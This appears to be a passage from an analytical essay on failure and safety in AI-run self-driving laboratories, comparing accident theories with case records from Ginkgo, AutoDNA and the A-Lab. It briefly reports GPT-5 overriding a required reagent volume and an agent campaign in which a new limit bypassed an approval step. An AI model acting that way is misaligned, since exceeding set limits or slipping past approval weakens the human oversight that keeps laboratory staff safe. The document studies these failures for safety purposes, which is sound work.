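Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical assumption turns out to be wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. It wasn't a system accident in Perrow's sense, because a single structure failed from a known cause. Downer also denies that better organization would have prevented it. Engineers can't test every condition an aircraft will meet, so they have to choose the ones that matter using the same theory they are trying to test.

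American investigators instead blamed the airline's maintenance. Aloha replied that it had complied with every requirement, and it received few sanctions, if any. The industry also knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skin crack, so Hopkins could reasonably call this another missed warning. Downer's best answer is that an inspector who saw the tiny cracks would have had no reason to think them urgent. That seems right about the inspectors, but less so about the decision to rely on a test of a flawless fuselage.

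Chemistry has a clearer example. In August 1996 Karen Wetterhahn, a specialist in toxic metals at Dartmouth College, spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury on her hand. She was working in a fume hood with goggles and latex gloves, the standard precautions at the time. The liquid passed through the glove, but she noticed nothing wrong for about five months. She died in June 1997. The National Research Council concludes that she had worked safely to the best of anyone's knowledge. The case closely fits Downer's definition, though the Council doesn't use his term.

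Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, which would put laboratories that look for new materials at higher risk. Aircraft manufacturers lower the risk by being conservative. They were slow to adopt composite materials, partly because giving up aluminium meant giving up decades of knowledge about how it fails. A self-driving laboratory does the opposite by design, because the σ term in the planner's rule favours unfamiliar recipes. σ measures only the uncertainty in the model's yield prediction, so it doesn't indicate whether a mixture might explode.

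Vigilance can help prevent an epistemic accident from happening again, though it can't reveal a hazard that everyone has good reason to think is safe. Epistemic accidents tend to recur until someone finds the cause, because the false belief behind them applies to every similar machine. In 1954, for example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because stress had built up at the corners of their square windows, and investigators worked out the cause only after the second loss. By contrast, Downer thinks the exact combination of faults behind the system accident at Three Mile Island might never happen again. Reporting surprises quickly and sharing them widely therefore helps more against epistemic accidents than against system accidents.

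### Exploring in small steps

The first accident still has to be survivable, and a self-driving laboratory can often ensure this by making each new experiment a small, contained step. This is the best reply to Downer in defense of such laboratories.

For example, the heat-producing mixture from the discussion of batch sizes becomes dangerous 30 °C above its normal temperature, and a gram of it never gets that hot. A laboratory that went straight from one gram to one kilogram would find out about the danger with a kilogram already in the reactor. The table shows what happens if the laboratory increases the batch tenfold each time, with the same assumptions about heat loss.

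| Batch | Total heat released | Highest temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 100 J | 22 °C |
| 10 grams | 1,000 J | 33 °C |
| 100 grams | 10,000 J | 41 °C |
| 1 kilogram | 100,000 J | 45 °C |

The problem appears at ten grams, when the reaction releases a hundredth of the heat it would at a kilogram. Catching it doesn't require predicting it, only that someone measures the temperature at each step and has the authority to stop when it rises more than expected. This is probably the best argument that a laboratory exploring unknown chemistry can still be highly reliable.

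Small steps work less well when a tiny amount can do serious harm or the harm takes a long time to appear, and both are true of an escaped pathogen. A few drops were enough to kill Wetterhahn, so working on a smaller scale would not have helped much. If each experiment exposed people to a poison that took five months to cause symptoms, a self-driving laboratory running 30 experiments a day would complete about 4,500 before anyone fell ill.

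For these hazards, researchers have to decide in advance which substances and organisms the planner may not use. Those decisions depend on accepted knowledge, which may be wrong. The software also cannot find every limit on its own. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* treats safe exploration as an unsolved problem because the limits can change over time, and a laboratory discovers some of them only when an experiment fails.

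The National Research Council considers it impossible to remove all risk from research. It asks laboratories to control the hazards they can foresee, take general precautions against the rest, and be ready to respond. A sealed enclosure is a good general precaution because it protects people from many substances whose dangers are still unknown.

### Can an AI planner share in the vigilance?

If people are absent much of the time, software has to do some of the watching. Dietterich argued in 2019 that people and AI should together form a high-reliability organization. He was responding to a disaster in which the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The Navy then overhauled its training and adopted many high-reliability practices.

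In AIhub, Dietterich suggests that AI systems monitor themselves, the people around them and the environment for anomalies. They should combine several different models, so that an error in one is less likely to be critical, and they should know enough about everyone's expertise to send each problem to the right person. He would also let AI systems halt operations, as anyone in a high-reliability organization can.

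That power would suit a laboratory, provided that stopping leads to a safe state. A sensible version would let the AI stop a campaign but have a person decide whether to restart it. Dietterich also wants AI to watch the human team for complacency and overconfidence. This seems unwise in a university laboratory, where students already hesitate to report accidents and might say even less if software were assessing their attitude.

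Dietterich's most demanding condition is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. They identified 234 wanted people but also had 2,451 false alarms, or about ten for each correct match. Staff with enough time can check each match, but an officer with a body camera can't while facing someone who may be armed. A student woken at three in the morning by a reactor alarm on their phone is closer to the officer's position, so by Dietterich's standard a laboratory that relies on that student shouldn't run hazardous reactions overnight.

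Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, make a more general proposal about groups of AI agents. They think engineers should borrow from research on human organizations when they decide how to divide work among agents, how many to use and how to supervise them. An organizational principle *H* counts as an improvement on a baseline *H*₀ if

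E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

where *S* is the system, *R* is a measure of its performance, and E is the average over a set of tasks. This is a useful discipline, because it requires evidence that a principle works for machines. An average can hide a rare disaster, though. If a new rule saved an hour on each of 10,000 experiments and caused one extra fire, it would count as an improvement unless *R* rated the fire as worse than 10,000 lost hours.

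Xian and colleagues don't discuss laboratories, and they warn against treating agents like human staff, partly because agents don't consistently keep to their assigned roles over long exchanges. A laboratory that made one agent its safety officer would have to keep checking that the agent was still doing that job during a campaign of several days.

Vigilance also requires an agent to respond to evidence, and some of the research that Möller and colleagues cite is discouraging. The agent that was given shuffled results hardly reacted to them, and in the catalyst search only people caught the language model's reasoning errors. That model also kept to a narrow group of recipes. A team of chemists with the same budget of 160 experiments searched more widely and found a catalyst that was on average more active than those from two runs of the model.

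LabSafety Bench tests whether models recognize hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, in which models identify what could go wrong and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage in the scenarios, which are closer to real work. All of these models date from before 2026, so 70% probably understates how well a current planner can identify hazards.

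Even a model with a perfect score would need the independent checks that *Safe-SDL* proposes, because a model can only detect hazards that appear in its input.

*Labference* (2026) tests whether a robot changes its next action when the last one has an unexpected result, which is closer to vigilance. Its developers have designed three kinds of task: balancing tubes in a centrifuge, finding a particular tube after its rack has moved, and weighing. So far they have published results only for an easy, simulated version of the weighing task.

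In that task, a sample of unknown mass sits on a balance. The robot has to bring the total to a target by adding a single weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the balance reads 130 grams and the target is 180, the robot should add the 50-gram weight. Two of the systems were robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The developers trained each on 180 demonstrations. The third used a GPT model to control the robot.

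| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

Picking one of the four weights at random would be right about 25% of the time, so the two robot-control models showed no sign of using the balance reading. They could still move weights competently. In one trial the balance needed another 10 grams, but π0.5 added 100 grams. An observer who checked only whether the robot had placed a weight on the balance would have recorded a success.

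The GPT-driven system did much better and failed only when a weight slipped from its grip. But with only ten trials, a system that chose correctly three times in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The conditions also differed between the systems, so the table isn't a strict comparison.

Speed is a bigger problem. The GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computation for each trial, compared with about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the model was computing, but a real reaction would continue, and the one in the earlier cooling example becomes dangerous after six minutes.

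Today's AI planners therefore seem better suited to vigilance tasks that don't need a fast response, such as reviewing the night's halts, checking a strange spectrum or noticing that three faults involve the same batch of vials. For an emergency, a simple interlock that closes a valve when a temperature passes its limit is a better choice. Based on their own campaigns, Möller and colleagues similarly recommend that fixed safety interlocks and explicit human authorization continue to limit what agents can do as they gain more control over laboratory equipment.

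## What each theory predicts and what the failure record shows

Normal accident theory, high-reliability theory and systems safety predict different ways for a self-driving laboratory to fail. Their founders wrote about reactors, ships and spacecraft, so the predictions in the table apply their ideas to a new setting. The last row is a baseline, which assumes that most failures in any laboratory probably have one ordinary cause, such as a worn gripper. A theory deserves credit only if it explains something the baseline doesn't.

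| Explanation | Typical serious failure | What investigators should find | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Rare, with several small, familiar faults combining, often including a safeguard | Operators could not work out what was happening in time | Complex, tightly coupled laboratories have no more of these failures than simple ones |
| High-reliability theory | The same kinds of failure everywhere, but more often in badly organized laboratories | Someone noticed a warning sign beforehand and nobody acted on it | Similar equipment fails equally often under good and bad organization |
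| Systems safety | Harm occurs although every part works as specified | A limit on how the parts interact was missing or unenforced | Laboratories that analyse hazards and enforce limits fail as often as those that don't |
| Ordinary failure | One fault causes harm by a foreseeable route | Repairing one part or correcting one line of code solves the problem | Many failures involve several faults, or none |

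### GPT-5 at Ginkgo

Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI produced a fairly detailed account of small failures in their work on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein in a mixture of DNA and the contents of broken-open bacteria rather than in living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them, and the results went back to the model. Over six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, and the cost of making a test protein fell to 40% below the best published figure.

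People did a good deal of the work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe human intervention as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of contributions includes other tasks. Eight people loaded materials and did the manual experiments, five helped with software during the runs, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions for the robots, because the researchers wanted GPT-5 to concentrate on the biology.

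Staff also changed the chemistry. In the first round, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%, and GPT-5 generated notes that criticized this. Staff diluted some of the stock solutions so that the equipment could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming. Typical variation fell to 17%. Staff treated odd data as a warning about the system, as high-reliability theory recommends. This is only one example, though, and the main text doesn't report how often staff had to rescue a run.

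Software checked every design against requirements such as the plate layout and permitted volumes. The researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check. The laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed, and staff discovered only afterwards that two were flawed.

In one case, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for other reagents, and the wells received too much liquid. Staff then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well received only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and produced no protein.

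Two flaws in 480 plates is a rate of 0.4%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 1.5%. The conversion mistake was an ordinary failure. The overfilled plate fits Leveson's account better, because the equipment worked but the software lacked a necessary limit.

The campaign also had an interaction that involved no mistake. Ginkgo normally incubated the plates for 20 hours, but sometimes for as long as 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 didn't receive the actual times until the fourth round, so before then a mixture could have looked better than it was because other work had delayed its plate. Smith and colleagues don't report that this misled the model, and nobody was in danger. But a busy schedule could have affected GPT-5's choices through a connection it had no information about.

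### AutoDNA

AI agents have a wider role in AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agents choose reagents, write the instrument code and interpret the results. The work appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. In its longest demonstration, the laboratory stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly. This took 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江 (2026) in the China Science Daily report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*.

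*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) summarizes the human help that the paper also describes. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, interpreted some results and stepped in after a few equipment failures. Turner doesn't say how many failures there were or which demonstrations they affected, so his summary gives no intervention rate.

Recovery from failures is important in a run this long. If all 11,382 operations had to work the first time, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the run about a 1 in 88,000 chance of success. A 50% chance would require a failure rate of about 1 in 16,000. Either AutoDNA's operations were extraordinarily reliable, or the software or the staff could correct at least some failures along the way. The second explanation seems more likely.

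AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before running it, which could catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in place. Outside researchers still disagreed with the team about oversight. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who worried that the people who set up the operation are then no longer in the loop. Haibo Chen, one of the developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with human authorization and a way to pause experiments in progress.

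AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions. It corrects some of its own errors but still needs an expert in the loop, according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

### How a doubtful result passed through the A-Lab

The most consequential error in the published record concerned the A-Lab's claims about new materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

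The A-Lab identified its products with X-rays, which scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models estimated which compounds were in each powder. Another program then adjusted a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matched the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the target made up more than half the powder, the synthesis counted as a success. Otherwise the planner tried another recipe.

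An incorrect identification could therefore end the search for a material that the laboratory hadn't made. It could also affect later searches, because the A-Lab kept a database of the reactions it had observed, 88 by the end, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from them. A wrong entry might have led it to skip a recipe that would have worked.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the claimed materials and concluded that none was new. They found the automated Rietveld analysis unreliable and thought that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with a disordered structure. In a disordered crystal, two metals such as iron and chromium share positions at random instead of each having its own, and X-rays can't always distinguish the two arrangements.

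The A-Lab had a common-mode weakness. The Materials Project database lists compounds as ordered structures because its calculations can't represent a position that is half one metal and half another. The A-Lab chose its targets from this database and used the same structures to calculate the X-ray patterns it expected to see. The assumption of order therefore affected both the choice of targets and the test for whether the laboratory had made them. Adding another program to analyse the same X-ray pattern wouldn't have helped much, but a different kind of measurement might have.

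The researchers later reanalysed the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that the laboratory had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

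This settles only part of the dispute. In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues effectively concede the point about novelty, and in the corrected paper they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. But Leeman and colleagues thought most of the products were wrongly identified, whereas Szymanski and colleagues say they could explain the 36 patterns only by including the target.

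The software raised no alarm because the experiments had met its criteria for success. The laboratory produced the results in 17 days, but outside chemists published their critique about three months after the paper appeared, and the correction took more than two years. People had written and reviewed the paper, so human checks failed as well as automated ones. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. That would have made the original claim easier to assess.

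### Classifying the failures

The next table classifies the best-documented failures in working self-driving laboratories. It leaves out RABIT's bugs, which researchers planted. Some classifications are debatable because the published accounts are short.

| Case | What went wrong | Best explanation | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab's night halts | A rack jams or a sample spills | Ordinary failure | Delay |
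| Atomic-scale microscope | A motor jammed, and the agent misread the lack of movement | Ordinary failure, made worse by indirect information | Lost time |
| Ginkgo's sugar-only plate | GPT-5 converted a unit wrongly | Ordinary failure | One wasted plate |
| Ginkgo's overfilled plate | The software didn't protect a required volume | Systems safety | One flawed plate |
| The 28-reaction campaign | A new injection limit bypassed the approval step | Systems safety | None |
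| A-Lab's identifications | The targets and the test relied on the same assumption | Systems safety | Doubtful results and a corrected paper |
| Droplet experiment | A shifted light combined with a misleading score for failed tests | Normal accident theory, on a very small scale | Part of a three-hour session |

None of these cases meets Perrow's full definition of a system accident. The droplet experiment comes closest, but it didn't disrupt a whole subsystem and an experimentalist found the cause during the session, so Perrow would call it an incident.

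If a laboratory's published results count as part of the system, the A-Lab's error did more damage. But it came mainly from one assumption used in two places, and there is no sign that several separate failures combined.

High-reliability theory has no row because it is mainly about differences between organizations, which a single case can't show. None of these accounts describes a warning that staff ignored. That's weak evidence against the theory, since researchers have little reason to mention one in a paper about their own laboratory.

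Systems safety does rather well in this table, partly because its category is broad. Its better examples are those where engineers could have identified the missing limit beforehand. For example, according to Sisson, researchers in the A-Lab's early days rigged a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. A start button normally ensures that someone is at the machine when it starts, so an engineer who automates the button should ask whether anything depended on that person being there.

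### What 36,000 runs can show

Smith and colleagues describe no serious accident in their 36,000 tests. If the tests were independent and each had the same probability *p* of a serious accident, solving (1 − *p*)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 would give a 95% confidence upper bound on *p* of about 3/36,000, or 1 in 12,000.

But these runs were not independent. They used the same equipment, software and staff, and about 60 mixtures typically shared a plate. If the platform has a hidden flaw that only matters in a heatwave, then 36,000 runs in cool weather provide no evidence about it. A standard correction for related observations replaces the number of runs *n* with an effective number:

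*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of different runs, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always have the same outcome. Nobody has measured ρ for this platform, so the values in the table are only examples.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of runs | Highest plausible accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.001 | about 970 | 1 in 325 |
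| 0.01 | about 100 | 1 in 33 |

A correlation of 0.01 between runs makes the evidence from 36,000 runs in one laboratory 360 times weaker. Ten laboratories with 3,600 runs each would provide much better evidence, because their runs would be less likely to share a hidden flaw.

The hazard also differs between experiments. Each of Ginkgo's mixtures contained 20 microlitres of mostly watery liquid, which could hardly have caused a serious accident whatever the software did. Even a perfect record with such mixtures is almost no evidence about the safety of a laboratory that runs heat-producing reactions.

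### Why the record is so thin

Researchers usually publish a paper when a laboratory has worked. They may mention a failure that taught them something, as Smith and colleagues did, but a journal is unlikely to publish a paper about a jammed rack. Near misses are even less likely to appear in print. A company may also worry that customers will take a long list of faults as a sign of poor equipment, when it may only mean that the staff keep careful records.

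Some failures never become reportable incidents. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of automated biology.

The rates that laboratories do publish are hard to compare because they count different units. About 3.1% of the A-Lab's tasks hit an error, software checks refused or deferred 2.6% of the agent's calls in the 28-reaction campaign, and 0.4% of GPT-5's plates at Ginkgo's laboratory were flawed. A refused call may also mean that a safeguard worked. Ginkgo's lower figure therefore doesn't show that its laboratory was the most reliable.

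Seven cases are also far too few to test normal accident theory. Perrow estimated that at most 1% of the events reported by nuclear plants were system accidents. If the same proportion held in self-driving laboratories, seven randomly chosen failures would include no system accident at least 93% of the time, so finding none is the expected result even if the theory is correct.

If 1% of events are system accidents, a sample of about 300 events would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The A-Lab's total of roughly 277 task errors is close to that, but Fei and colleagues report them mainly as counts. Full descriptions would be much more useful. Researchers could use even one laboratory's complete fault log to see how often two or more faults combine.

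More small failures still might not reveal much about large ones. Fixing every jammed rack would make the A-Lab run more smoothly, but it wouldn't show whether a larger reactor could overheat. Near misses are most informative when they share a mechanism with the accident people want to prevent. For example, an alarm that fails during a harmless experiment might also fail during a dangerous one.

### Are the theories really rivals?

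A fatal crash in 2018 shows how hard it is to choose between the theories from one case, even a well-documented one. That March, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash using 48 investigative reports and other published accounts.

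The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a function meant to prevent unnecessary braking then delayed any emergency action by one second. Uber disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the human operator was looking away from the road.

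Perrow could point to the combination of faults and to a safeguard against false alarms that delayed the response. Leveson could reply that much of the software did what its designers intended, and that they had wrongly assumed the operator would intervene. High-reliability theorists could point out that Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one and had no safety management system, and that staff couldn't halt testing if they had a concern. Former and current staff also told reporters that the company didn't always act quickly on safety problems.

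All three explanations seem partly right. The crash doesn't clearly meet Perrow's definition, because the operator wasn't watching, so we can't tell whether the situation was impossible to understand. The crash is also a reason to be cautious about long safety records, since Uber's cars had driven that test circuit about 50,000 times. A system with a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone on each independent run would have nearly an even chance of completing 36,000 runs without a death.

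Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia argued in *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory* (2009) that the two theories seem to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. Their argument is persuasive for many laboratory accidents. In the months before a reaction overheats, staff can repair a sensor or investigate an odd reading, and high-reliability theory is a good guide to whether they will. Perrow's theory is more useful for the minutes after several faults have combined, when even a careful crew may not understand what is happening.

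Some disagreements remain, however. For example, a laboratory deciding whether to install a second alarm would still get different advice from the two theories.

Shrivastava and colleagues recognized that looking at different times doesn't make either theory easier to refute. If a complex laboratory has no accident for twenty years, a defender of normal accident theory can say that it wasn't really tightly coupled, just as a defender of high-reliability theory can say after an accident that the laboratory wasn't really a high-reliability organization. Hopkins's complaint about vague concepts applies to both theories. Researchers can prevent this relabelling by scoring the laboratories before anyone knows which will fail.

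### A study that could tell them apart

A useful study might follow 20 self-driving laboratories for two years. The laboratories should use similar equipment but differ in how they organize the work, how closely its steps depend on one another and how thoroughly they analyse hazards. Universities, companies and shared facilities should all take part, since universities alone would vary too little in how people work.

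Before the study began, independent raters would score each process on Perrow's signs of complexity and coupling. Staff would complete a survey of the five high-reliability processes, like the one Vogus and Sutcliffe developed for hospital units. Engineers would list the safety limits each process needs and record the fraction that the laboratory enforces. The researchers would publish the scoring rules in advance and wouldn't change the scores afterwards.

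The results could then go into a model such as

log λ = *a* + *bS* + *cM* + *dE* + *fSM*

where λ is a laboratory's rate of failures per run, *S* is its score for complexity and coupling, *M* its score for high-reliability practices and *E* the fraction of safety limits it enforces. The letters *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *f* are numbers that researchers estimate from the data. The combined effect of good organization is *c* + *fS*, which can change as a process becomes more complex and tightly coupled.

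Normal accident theory predicts that *b* is positive and that *c* + *fS* is close to zero for system accidents when *S* is high. High-reliability theory predicts that *c* + *fS* stays clearly negative even then, meaning good organization still prevents failures. Systems safety predicts a negative *d*. All three could be partly right, but the study would at least show which effect was largest. Twenty laboratories would give only rough estimates, so the researchers should test a few predictions chosen in advance.

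Serious accidents would probably be too rare to use as the main outcome. If every laboratory performed 30 runs a day, the study would cover 438,000 runs. At one accident per 12,000 runs, there would be about 36 accidents. If half the laboratories were well organized and good organization halved the accident rate, the accidents would split about 24 to 12, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. At one per 100,000 runs, there would be only about four accidents, too few for a useful comparison.

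The researchers would therefore need to record every halt, human intervention, false alarm and discarded result, along with the severity of each event and the number of runs. Reviewers who didn't know which laboratory an event came from would decide whether it had one cause, several interacting causes or no broken part, and check for earlier warnings. Since well-run laboratories may report more near misses, the researchers should inspect a random sample of machine logs and video to see how many events each laboratory had missed.

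Planted faults would provide a fairer comparison. Using harmless materials, the researchers could introduce one fault at a time and then two together, and measure how long staff took to find the cause. Suppose staff needed 5 minutes to diagnose a blocked tube and 10 minutes to diagnose a faulty sensor. If both together took 15 minutes, staff would be solving two separate problems, but if they took two hours because each fault disguised the other, that would be direct evidence of Perrow's interactive complexity.

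The study could also test whether high-reliability practices cause better results. Half the laboratories, chosen at random, could begin to review all halts weekly and give technicians the right to stop any run. If these laboratories then found planted faults sooner and had fewer harmful failures than the others, better equipment or more careful staff would be unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers would have to analyze the most complex and tightly coupled processes separately, because an improvement only in simple processes would not contradict Perrow's main claim.
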